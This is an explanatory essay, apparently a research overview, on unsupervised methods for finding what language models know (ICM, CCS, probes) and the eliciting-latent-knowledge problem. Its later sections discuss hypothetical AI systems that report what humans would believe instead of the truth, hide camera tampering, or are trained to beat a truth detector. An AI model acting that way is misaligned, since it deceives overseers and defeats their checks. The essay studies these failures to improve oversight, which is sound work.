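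However, one of ICM's authors had replicated the main findings with separate code and a different model, and Alizadeh and colleagues got good results on new data. The method can work, but its search seems unstable.

### The labels hidden in TruthfulQA's consistency rule

The TruthfulQA result has another weakness. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the experiments on that dataset used a different rule from the one in the table above. It required two answers to the same question to have the same label if their correct labels were the same, and different labels otherwise. The rule therefore used the correct labels to divide each question's answers into groups, which left only two possible labellings per question, the correct one and its reverse, however many answers there were.

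One question is about the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government. The proposed answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg, which are all wrong. Under the rule, all four must get the same label, "True" or "False". A model that can't reliably judge Saint Petersburg on its own can still label it correctly if it recognises that London is a capital. The answers also contradict one another, so the model may assign a lower probability to a prompt that labels them all "True" than to one that labels them all "False".

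The advantage can be large. Suppose a question has five answers, and the model judges each one correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors. If the answers are already correctly partitioned into two groups, the five judgements become votes on which group is true, and the majority labels all five answers correctly 84% of the time. Five labelled examples would pick the right orientation equally often for a partition that is 70% accurate. In practice, errors on the same question are probably related, which would reduce the gain.

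The 90.9% is therefore not a fair measure of learning without labels. But the leak affected the labels for the training examples, and the trained model then had to judge the test answers without the rule. ICM also did only moderately worse on TruthfulQA with no consistency rule, so the leak probably explains part of the result but not most of it. The GSM8K and Alpaca results don't have this problem.

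### Other methods that begin with the model's answers

Several other label-free methods rely on the same anchor. *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners* (Gadetsky, Atanov et al., 2025) looks for the set of answers with the highest joint probability. One version trains the model towards such answers, starting from the ones it already gives. An entropy term prevents constant answers but doesn't affect which label is which, so the starting point and the joint probability determine that. Across 13 language tasks, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 23 percentage points on average.

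In *Flip-Flop Consistency*, Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2025) use different phrasings of a question as the views. They ask the model each question in 4 to 15 ways and train it to always give the answer that more than half of the phrasings produce. Questions without a majority answer don't contribute to the training. On average across 11 datasets, agreement between phrasings rose by 11.6 percentage points and the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, rose by 8.9.

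An older method, tested for comparison, pulls the answers to different phrasings towards one another without singling out the majority answer. It raised the F1 score by only 1.4 points and didn't improve agreement. A majority vote gives the model a definite answer to train towards, though that answer may be wrong.

### What if the model misuses the word "true"?

In all these cases, "without labels" means that nobody labelled examples of the task for the method. The model has still learnt from human text how people use "true" and "false". Qiu, Ismail and colleagues conclude that the pretrained model already contains the supervision. They consider the search for coherent answers unsupervised, but the whole process, including pretraining, semi-supervised.

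This kind of anchor is only as reliable as the model's use of the words "True" and "False". Suppose a copy of a model always swaps the two words, both in its answers and in how it interprets the examples in its prompt. Every reversed labelling then has the same mutual predictability for the copy as the original labelling has for the original model. If the consistency rule is the comparison rule, ICM would produce the reversed labels with the same score, so the score could not be used to detect the swap.

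A rule that relates several answers, such as "at most one is true", would reveal the swap but not correct it. Given one right answer and two wrong ones, the copy's preferred labels are "false, true, true". To satisfy the rule, Shrivastava and colleagues' method would keep "true" only for the answer that the copy rates highest, which is one of the wrong ones. One of the three labels would then be correct, instead of none.

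A complete swap would be easy to notice because the model would also get simple facts wrong. A model that uses "true" correctly for simple facts but applies it to whatever people believe on difficult questions would be harder to notice. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that their methods may fail in this way when a false belief is consistent and prominent in the model. In the SmartVault example, such a model would give wrong answers in exactly the cases that people can't check.

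## Do the two groups found separate true from false at all?

The anchors in the previous sections identify which group to call true, but that is enough only if the groups separate true statements from false ones. Suppose a method puts the four earlier statements about numbers and capitals in one group and the four about animals and chemicals in the other. Each group then contains two true statements and two false ones, so accuracy is 50% whichever group we call true. A single labelled example, which can correct reversed names, therefore cannot raise the accuracy here.

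### Any yes-or-no property has a perfect probe

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the CCS loss doesn't favour truth over any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h(q) be 1 if question q has the property and 0 if it doesn't, and consider the probe with

p⁺ = h(q) and p⁻ = 1 − h(q).

The two probabilities add up to 1, so the consistency loss is zero, and one of them is 0, so the confidence loss is zero too. The averaged prediction is ½[h(q) + h(q)] = h(q), so the probe answers "yes" to exactly the questions with the property. The table compares a truth probe with one that detects whether a question mentions an animal.

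| Question | Right answer | Truth probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Animal probe (p⁺, p⁻) | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are whales mammals? | yes | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Are sharks mammals? | no | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 0 |
| Is seven a prime number? | yes | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| Is nine a prime number? | no | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 |

A second theorem covers probes that are less than certain. Replacing p with 1 − p reverses an answer without changing the symmetric version of the loss. We can do this for any set of questions, so we can turn any probe into one that has the same loss and gives any answers we choose.

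Both theorems hold because the loss is an average of terms, one for each question. No term compares two questions, so the loss doesn't connect the answer about sharks with the answer about whales.

### One bit for the names, n − 1 for the groups

If the probe can output anything, it can give either answer to each of n questions at zero loss, so 2ⁿ labellings have zero loss. Two of these are the correct labelling and its reverse. Eight questions have 256 labellings, or 128 pairs of a labelling and its reverse. Picking the right pair takes seven bits, and picking the right labelling within it takes one. With 400 questions there are about 2.6 × 10¹²⁰ labellings, and choosing between the correct labelling and its reverse accounts for one of the 400 missing bits.

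Real CCS probes are linear, and Farquhar and colleagues point out that their theorems don't show that a linear probe can express every labelling or that training would find it. On a small training set, though, a linear probe can fit almost any labelling. GPT-J's activations are lists of 4,096 numbers. If the activations of all the texts are linearly independent before CCS subtracts the means, a linear probe can reproduce any labelling that uses both answers, with a loss arbitrarily close to zero. The activations can be linearly independent for up to about 2,000 contrast pairs. This argument follows from linear algebra and is not a published result about CCS. It is consistent with the finding in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* that CCS probes badly overfit their training data.

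In practice, the choice of direction is narrower because training reaches some directions more easily than others, and a useful direction must also work on new questions. Farquhar and colleagues say that the prompt, the training algorithm and the model influence which probe CCS learns, but they see no principled reason why these should favour truth.

### Why contrast pairs are not independent views

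Under the co-training theorem, if two views are conditionally independent given the label, agreement between them determines the two groups but not which is true and which is false. Contrast pairs don't meet this condition because both members contain the whole question, so they share its topic, length and tone whatever the right answer is.

Some features, such as whether the question mentions an animal, can be read from either member of a pair. If a share r of the questions whose right answer is "yes" have such a feature, then both members have it with probability r among those questions. Conditional independence given the right answer would make this probability r², which equals r only if r is 0 or 1. The same holds for questions whose right answer is "no". Under conditional independence, any shared feature would therefore have to be the right answer, its reverse, or a constant.

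In real data, half of the questions might mention an animal regardless of the answer. Both members of a pair would then mention one 50% of the time, whereas conditional independence would require 25%. A method that looks for agreement could find any such feature instead of truth.

### An inserted word and a stated opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS finds such rivals in practice, using film reviews and Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. They added either "Banana" or "Shed" to each prompt at random, so that each word appeared in half of the prompts. They then trained CCS from 50 sets of random starting weights, and also tried PCA and k-means.

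Without the extra word, all three methods usually separated positive reviews from negative ones. With it, their accuracy at this fell to about 50%. PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead, as did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy. The researchers had used the true labels to choose the better orientation, so swapped labels can't explain the drop.

The second experiment used a more natural distraction. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her opinion of the review, again randomly chosen as positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately but got the review's sentiment right only about half the time.

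These results varied with the model and the task. T5-FLAN-XXL, which had extra training in following instructions, was more resistant to the random words, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before it had a clear effect. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still did well on Chinchilla despite the random words, because the right answer stood out more than the words.

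In a third experiment, Alice gave no opinion on the test text. In the prompt's examples, she named topics correctly except when the text was about a company, where she deliberately answered wrong because she disliked capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answers on these texts, while CCS still did well on the other topics. Such a probe has one orientation for companies and the opposite one for everything else, so swapping the names of its two groups would only move its errors from one half of the texts to the other. PCA and k-means mostly stayed accurate here.

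### How did the word survive normalisation?

The result with the random words is puzzling at first because both members of a pair end in the same word. A direction that detects only "Banana" therefore gives them the same score, and equal probabilities have a loss of at least 0.2, far above the minimum of 0. To give the two members opposite scores, a probe must combine the word with the answer before it, "positive" or "negative". But CCS subtracts the mean activation for each answer to remove information about which answer the text contains.

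For this reason, Marks doubted that the results were possible (*What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, 2024). Rohin Shah, who co-wrote the paper that reported them, replied that language models often store the "exclusive or" (XOR) of two features along its own direction. XOR is true when exactly one of two things is true. In the table, 1 and −1 stand for the two values of each feature.

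| Word | Answer in the text | Word direction | Answer direction | Combined direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banana | positive | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Banana | negative | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Shed | positive | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Shed | negative | −1 | −1 | 1 |

Subtracting the means turns the answer column into zeros. It doesn't change the combined column, because the average there is already zero for "positive" texts and for "negative" ones. The combined direction also gives opposite values to the two members of each pair, as CCS requires. A text is true when its answer matches the review, so truth has the same structure, and subtracting the means preserves it too.

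Marks set out to prove Shah wrong but conceded that Shah was right after testing Llama-2-13B on statements about the locations of cities. Half of the statements began with "Alice:" and half with "Bob:", and half contained "not". The model has no obvious use for the XOR of these two features, but a linear probe classified it almost perfectly. When Marks subtracted the means of statements with and without "not", probes could no longer detect the word "not" but could still detect the XOR.

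The effect may be weaker in some models. In a reply to the post, another researcher reported over 90% accuracy on two separate features in a different model, but at most 75% on their XOR. Marks and Shah both expect most such combinations to be less salient than the features that form them, meaning that they stand out less in the activations. Variance is one measure of salience.

Suppose that the differences between the two members of a pair are 2 or −2 along the truth direction and 3 or −3 along the combined direction, and that the directions are at right angles and the differences along them are unrelated. The variances are 4 and 9, so PCA returns the combined direction and classifies half the reviews correctly. If the differences along the truth direction were 3.1 or −3.1 instead, PCA would return the truth direction and classify every review correctly. More data of the same kind wouldn't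 change either outcome.

Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) developed a remedy in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They average the activations of the two members of each pair, which keeps what the members share and cancels what differs. They then cluster these averages and subtract the means separately within each cluster. If every text in a cluster ends in "Banana", the combined direction has the same values as the answer direction, so the subtraction removes it. The truth direction survives if the cluster contains both positive and negative reviews.

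In a version of the random-word test on Mistral-7B, this raised CCS's accuracy from 53% to 77% and PCA's from 51% to 81%. A probe trained with labels reached 94%. But Canavan and colleagues found no appreciable improvement when the distraction was a professor's stated answer to a mathematics problem.

### When truth stands out

Burns and colleagues based CCS on the idea that truth satisfies consistency properties that few other features in a model satisfy. The theorems show that the loss alone can't justify this idea, but they don't establish how many other consistent features a real model represents saliently.

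On ordinary prompts, CCS often found truth. If it picked at random from the 2⁴⁰⁰ possible labellings of 400 questions, the chance of reaching 70% accuracy, whichever group is called true, would be less than one in a trillion. Truth, or something that closely matches it on these datasets, must therefore be among the more salient features.

Roger reports that a single CCS probe trained on several datasets together did about as well as separate probes for each. A quirk of the film reviews would not help much with questions on other subjects, so the probe must have been using a feature the datasets share. Roger cautions that this shared feature need not be what the model believes.

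How well these methods separate true from false also depends on wording that should be irrelevant. On TruthfulQA, Farquhar and colleagues got better results from Chinchilla by adding an instruction to interpret each question literally, especially with PCA and k-means. With GPT-J, Roger found that adding a phrase such as "That's right!" to the end of each text lowered CCS's accuracy in the last layer, but not that of a probe trained with labels. CCS's accuracy fell less eight layers earlier, and UnifiedQA, a model trained to answer questions, was unaffected.

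Salience could make the problem manageable. If only a thousand features were salient and consistent enough to be candidates, ten bits would identify the right one, however many questions there were. Burns hoped the number of candidates would be small. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this, because predicting text from the internet rewards a model for representing what many different political groups, cultures and famous people believe.

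### Twenty probes at right angles

Roger tried to find out how many truth-like directions there are. After training a CCS probe, he trained a second whose direction had to be at right angles to the first, then a third at right angles to both, and so on up to 20. Accuracy fell only slightly. On UnifiedQA, with all datasets combined, it went from 92% for the first probe to 91% for the second.

Roger concludes that CCS finds one of many truth-like directions, and that identifying the model's beliefs among them could be hard. Combining good directions often produces another good one. If each of the 20 good directions can be included or left out, there are 2²⁰ combinations, so he estimates that choosing one takes at least 20 bits.

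Burns replied that different directions need not give different answers. Suppose every true statement has activations (1, 1, …, 1) and every false one (−1, −1, …, −1). The coordinate directions are all at right angles to one another, but each separates true from false perfectly, so they all produce the same partition. Roger's own results partly support this. When he removed the single direction connecting the average true text to the average false one, the accuracy of both CCS and probes trained with labels fell to about 50%.

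The accuracy figures also limit how much the probes can differ. If one is wrong on 8% of questions and another on 9%, they disagree on at most 17% once both have the right orientation. So finding 20 directions is weak evidence for 20 very different partitions. But disagreement on even a few percent of questions would be serious if those were the ones people can't check.

### Features that compete with truth

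Nobody would add "Banana" to real data, so Canavan and colleagues looked for more realistic rivals. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B compared a correct and an incorrect solution to a school mathematics problem. The researchers added one of three features to the problems, each unrelated to which solution was right:

| Added feature | Typical change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| A professor's stated answer, matching one solution | a drop of more than 10 points |
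| Extra or changed punctuation in one solution | within 5 points |
| Past or future tense in one solution | within 2 points |

They suggest that the professor's answer does the most damage because it is the most salient to the model.

They also used existing datasets that naturally contain two competing features. One consists of political statements labelled for factual correctness and political leaning, which are uncorrelated. With prompts about leaning, every method's answers matched leaning better than correctness. With prompts about correctness, this was still true for every method except ensembles of principal components.

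The other dataset contains comments from news sites. When the prompt asked whether a comment was sexually explicit, most methods' answers matched the toxicity labels about as well or better. The exception was bootstrapped prompting, which reuses the model's own answers as examples.

Orientation explains little of these failures, because the unsupervised probes were oriented with labels. Most of the prompting methods produced the wrong partition even though they had an anchor and a clear description of the task.

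### Unbalanced training sets

The two groups can also fail to separate true from false because truth varies too little in the training data. In the earlier example with film reviews, we assumed equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. Subtracting the means then left a difference between the two members of a pair of 2 when the review was positive and −2 when it was negative. If a share s of the reviews are positive, the differences become 4(1 − s) and −4s, with variance 16s(1 − s).

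| Share of positive reviews | Difference for a positive review | Difference for a negative review | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | −2 | 4 |
| 90% | 0.4 | −3.6 | 1.44 |
| 99% | 0.04 | −3.96 | 0.16 |
| 100% | 0 | none in the data | 0 |

At 99%, the truth direction has only 4% of its original variance, so the method can pick a much weaker feature instead. Even if it finds the right direction, positive reviews now lie close to the threshold of zero. Given random noise with standard deviation 1, about 2% of positive reviews fall on the wrong side in the balanced case, but 34% do when 90% of reviews are positive.

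On the mathematics problems mentioned earlier, training on only correct solutions hurt both CCS and PCA, but training on only incorrect ones hurt neither. The formula gives the same result for both extremes, so it can't explain the difference. Perhaps the model represents some incorrect solutions as more wrong than others, which would leave some variation along the truth direction.

On a more realistic dataset from computer security, Canavan and colleagues found that label-free methods did poorly even with balanced training data, partly because of salient features such as length. Unbalanced training data often made them worse. This matters because people looking for rare misbehaviour by an AI would have mostly harmless examples to train on.

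As a possible fix, they suggest getting rough labels by asking the model directly, then resampling the data until the two classes are about equal. But if those labels follow a feature more salient than truth, resampling would balance the data by that feature instead.

### Questions with no factual answer

Some statements belong in neither group. Canavan and colleagues combined solutions to mathematics problems with political claims about what should be done, such as how the law should treat the right to bear arms. A good method would give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and political claims scores in between. They measured this with

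relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²],

where G stands for the scores of the mathematics solutions, P for those of the political claims, and μ for the average of each. If all the political claims score exactly halfway between correct and incorrect solutions, and half of the solutions are correct, the measure is 100%. If the two sets of scores have the same distribution, it is 50%.

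With Llama 3.1 70B, every method that used no labels from the task scored below 60%, even though some had an AUROC above 0.8 on the mathematics. CCS scored low because it mostly separated mathematics from politics, which the researchers attribute partly to how different the two sources are. Bootstrapped prompting scored low because it treated political claims as ordinary factual questions and ended up classifying all the liberal answers as correct. Swapping the names of the two groups would not improve either result.

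### Ensembles and easy labels

If truth is one of several salient features, a method could collect many candidates and then combine them or choose among them. The consensus ensembles described earlier combine them. An ensemble of principal components avoided following political leaning on the political statements, but ensembles didn't solve the same kind of problem on the news comments. A consensus can only reflect what the candidates have in common, which may be the wrong feature.

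The other approach uses correct labels from an easier task, here comparing the sizes of numbers. One version trains a probe on these labels and the CCS loss together. Another weights each candidate probe in proportion to exp[(AUROC − 0.5)/0.1], using its AUROC on the easy task. A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 gets about 55 times the weight of one at 0.5, and about 3,000 times the weight of one at 0.1. Labels from the easy task can therefore help with both ambiguities, by favouring probes that track truth and the right orientation of each.

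In the tests, these combinations sometimes did better than existing methods, but none was reliable across all three kinds of problem. Labels can rule out a rival to truth only if it gives different answers from truth on the labelled examples. For example, nobody states an opinion in the number comparisons, so a probe that gives the professor's opinion when there is one, and the truth otherwise, would get every easy question right.

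## What does this mean for finding out what a model knows?

Christiano and colleagues' report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) focuses on a system that reports what people would conclude instead of what the model knows. This system's answers match the truth on every question people can label.

### Two reporters with the same answers

In the SmartVault, one part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the camera will show. Christiano and colleagues add a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on break-ins simple enough for them to judge.

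To work out what this training could produce, they imagine that the predictor and a person each reason with a network of linked variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space, while the person has a single variable for where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond among the predictor's variables and converts its position into the person's terms. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the predicted video to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

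The table shows their answers to whether the diamond is safe, along with those of a reversed copy of each.

| Situation | Truth | Direct translator | Human simulator | Translator, reversed | Simulator, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guard stops the robber | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| The robber takes the diamond on camera | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| The robber takes it and fakes the video | no | no | yes | yes | no |

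A single checked case from either of the top two rows rules out both reversed reporters, so questions that people can answer are enough to settle the orientation, provided that it stays the same on other questions. But no number of these cases can separate the direct translator, which reports the model's knowledge, from the human simulator, which reports human opinion, because the two differ only in the bottom row, where people can't tell what happened.

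Adding training cases that people get wrong makes the problem worse. If people mislabel 10 cases out of 1,000, the human simulator reproduces all 1,000 labels and the direct translator reproduces only 990, so training favours the simulator.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turn this argument into theorems in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their example, an AI trained on an engineer's labels to judge whether code is correct may instead learn to predict the engineer's verdict, which is wrong when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. If the engineer makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that performs as well as possible under all conditions will copy the engineer. If the engineer makes mistakes only outside training, the AI may still copy the engineer if the training method does not favor any one of the AIs that perform equally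 well.

As with relabelled copies, the difficulty is that the scores are tied. The second theorem shows that training may produce the copy, not that it will. It also doesn't cover methods that break the tie by favouring some internal computations over others.

### Attempts to break the tie

One approach is to find cases that fool most people but whose answer somebody knows. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a trusted person could operate the vault, try to deceive the observers, and then label the result. These labels would rule out a reporter that copies the observers, but not one that reasons as well as anyone could with human concepts. Such a reporter would still miss tampering that exploits physics people don't understand.

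The blog posts that Wen and colleagues used are a real example of this. Their method was right far more often than the annotators, so label-free methods can be more accurate than human judgment on at least some tasks.

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising complexity, which might favour the direct translator because the human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. But if the predictor works with low-level physics, translating its variables into "diamond" and "room" could be more complicated than modelling human reasoning.

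Another idea is to look for inconsistencies between cases. Suppose two break-ins are almost identical, but the tampering is obvious in only one. A human simulator would report tampering only in that one, which should make people suspicious. But a reporter could also learn to look consistent. Christiano and colleagues suspect that there is always some way to cheat, because otherwise consistency checks would be enough to determine the truth. They leave open whether cheating might take so much more computation than honesty that training would favour the direct translator. In 2021, Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK has a solution that works even in the worst case.

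### Burns's case for a few extra bits

Collin Burns, who co-wrote the CCS paper, is more hopeful about consistency. In *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), he considers a future language model, "GPT-n", that knows things no person does. He expects it to represent what people would say, because this helps it predict human text. He also expects it to represent what is true, or to need only small changes to its prompt or training to do so. If a prompt contained correct answers to questions that no person can answer, GPT-n should predict that the next answer will be correct too. To do that, it needs to represent which answers are true.

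Burns's main hypothesis is that GPT-n "will consistently represent only a small number of different “truth-like” features". He reasons that tracking what people believe often helps predict text, but tracking what Bill Gates in particular believes seldom does. A method like CCS could then list the candidates, for example by finding one and searching for others that are uncorrelated with it. He usually imagines that one to three bits would still be missing at that point, and thinks that even ten would be manageable. He thinks "it's possible that getting to this stage is almost the full problem."

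Burns describes a test, proposed by Beth Barnes, for telling human opinion from the model's own view when only those two candidates remain. Researchers ask questions that only a superhuman model could answer. The feature for human opinion should give a probability of about 50%, because people don't know the answer, while the feature for the model's view should give a confident answer.

This test needs no labels, but it doesn't settle the orientation, because a probability of 5% is as confident as one of 95%. A researcher would need easy questions with known answers to orient the features, and hard questions, whose answers can stay unknown, to choose between them.

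GPT-n might also represent what a misaligned AI would say. These answers would differ from the model's own view exactly when the imagined AI lies. Burns suggests that lying has to be deliberate, so these disagreements should be easier to predict from the representations of the misaligned AI's answers than from those of the model's own view.

### Replies to Burns

One reader objected that people are often confident and wrong, especially when they think they have all the relevant information. Burns answered that researchers can choose questions on which people have no opinion, and the reader agreed that this might work. But a feature that matches human opinion where people are confident, and the model's knowledge where they aren't, would also pass the test. It would be wrong about the faked video, which people confidently believe.

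In another reply, a commenter disputed the number of candidates. Suppose a model represents each of d facts with a separate activation, which is 1 for the fact and −1 for its negation. A probe can give each activation a positive or a negative weight, and a fact and its negation will still get opposite scores. So 2^d directions are perfectly consistent. The commenter thought this arrangement unlikely, but expected real models to store groups of facts, such as those that one political party accepts and another rejects, which could combine in a similar way. A third reader countered that a model has room for only a limited number of features. The commenter replied that this limit doesn't apply, because CCS can find any direction with a low loss.

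A longer reply argued that the use of labels isn't the central issue. If the model represents truth very simply, such as along a single direction, ordinary training with labels and a preference for simple probes should find it, because almost all the cheating reporters are more complicated. The commenter thought honest reporting was more likely than not to be simpler, at least for some time after models pass human level. Burns put his own confidence at about 75–80%, but most of that depended on researchers being able to adjust the model's prompt or training.

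Burns also accepted that his proposal, as it stood, wouldn't work if people trained an AI to score well on it. A later review below his post praised the research direction but concluded that CCS in its original form doesn't look particularly promising for eliciting knowledge.

### What a reversed detector costs

Suppose the SmartVault's AI proposes 1,000 plans, 10 of which involve tampering with the camera. A detector correctly classifies 90% of the plans in each group. If its two labels are swapped, its accuracy is 10%.

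| | Correct orientation | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Tampered plans flagged | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Sound plans flagged | 99 of 990 | 891 of 990 |
| Plans passed as sound | 892 | 108 |
| Tampered share of passed plans | 0.1% | 8.3% |

The chance of tampering would be 1% if people chose a plan at random without a detector, but 8.3% if they chose among the plans that the reversed detector passes, so they would be safer without it.

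Reversing the detector's answers changes neither its confidence nor its consistency, so we can't use either to detect the reversal. Consistency can be poor evidence of accuracy in people too. Wen and colleagues report that the annotators who compared blog posts were perfectly consistent, even though they were often wrong.

People who know that tampering is rare can detect the reversal in this example from the number of flags, because they wouldn't believe 892 out of 1,000. This check fails when the two classes are equally common.

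### One reversal or many

A detector that is reversed on every topic is easy to catch if people can check any answers. If the partition is 90% accurate, checking one answer exposes the reversal nine times out of ten.

A detector that is reversed on only one topic is much harder to catch. If that topic makes up 5% of the questions, overall accuracy falls from 90% to 86%. In a random check of 100 answers, the sampling error is about 3 percentage points, so people could easily miss the drop. If they can't check any answers on that topic, they will still measure 90%. If 20 topics can each be reversed separately, a majority vote over five checked answers per topic still leaves a 16% chance of getting the direction wrong on at least one topic.

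In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found reversals limited to one subject. They trained a probe on the open model Gemma 3 27B, using basic questions such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. When the conversation opened by declaring an "opposite day", with a few deliberately wrong answers, the probe came to score false answers above true ones. They therefore added opposite-day examples to the probe's training data to find a direction that stayed the same whether or not the model was giving reversed answers.

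They then replayed a conversation in which an AI describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The new probe still scored true answers higher on basic questions, but scored false answers higher on questions related to the conversation. Someone who checked its orientation with basic facts would have missed this. The model's own answers changed similarly. After the conversation, it answered 95% of general factual questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about chakras had fallen from 77.8% to 0%.

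CCS was even less reliable. In 70 of 100 runs, it produced a probe that classified at least 90% of new basic questions correctly with no earlier conversation. After the long conversations, these 70 probes often scored at or below chance on related questions, and often below chance even on basic ones.

Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role and that its underlying beliefs may not have changed. In a staged argument between two AIs about whether they are conscious, the probe's scores swung back and forth as the speaker changed. If the model is playing a role, the probe may be tracking what the current character would assert. Such a probe matches the truth on basic questions, as the human simulator does, but looks reversed when the character is wrong about a whole subject.

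Wording can also cause a reversal. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tests classifiers that use only a statement's words, not a model's activations. In two cases, classifiers trained on one set of true and false statements scored well below 50% on another, because wording that went with true statements in the first set went with false ones in the second. A probe that relied on such cues could reverse even if the model represented truth the same way in both sets.

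### Which uses need the names?

People need the right orientation to flag false statements, to choose a plan because the reporter calls it safe, or to reward a model for telling the truth. With the wrong orientation, the reward would train the model to say false things.

Other uses need only the partition. Suppose a model states that the camera will be sound under plan A and under plan B, but a probe puts the two statements in different groups. If the partition is right, one statement is false whichever group is true, so people know to inspect both plans. If the partition is 90% accurate and its errors are independent, such comparisons are right 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, even if the probe is reversed. But if the two statements concern different topics and the probe is reversed on only one topic, the figure falls to 18%.

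Comparisons also fail if the probe follows human opinion, because it then puts a well-disguised theft in the same group as an uneventful night. Another reply to Burns suggests a way to avoid choosing the right probe. Researchers would start with cases that are obviously good, and flag a new case if any consistent and salient probe puts it in a different group from them. Each probe's orientation doesn't matter, because new cases are compared with the good ones. If one of the probes follows the model's knowledge, it will separate the faked video from the good cases, even if nobody knows which probe that is.

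The method's drawback is false alarms, for example when a harmless plan looks like a theft to people. If a great many probes qualify, at least one will separate almost any new case from the good ones, so the method will flag nearly everything. This proposal, too, therefore depends on Burns's hypothesis that few features in a model behave like truth.
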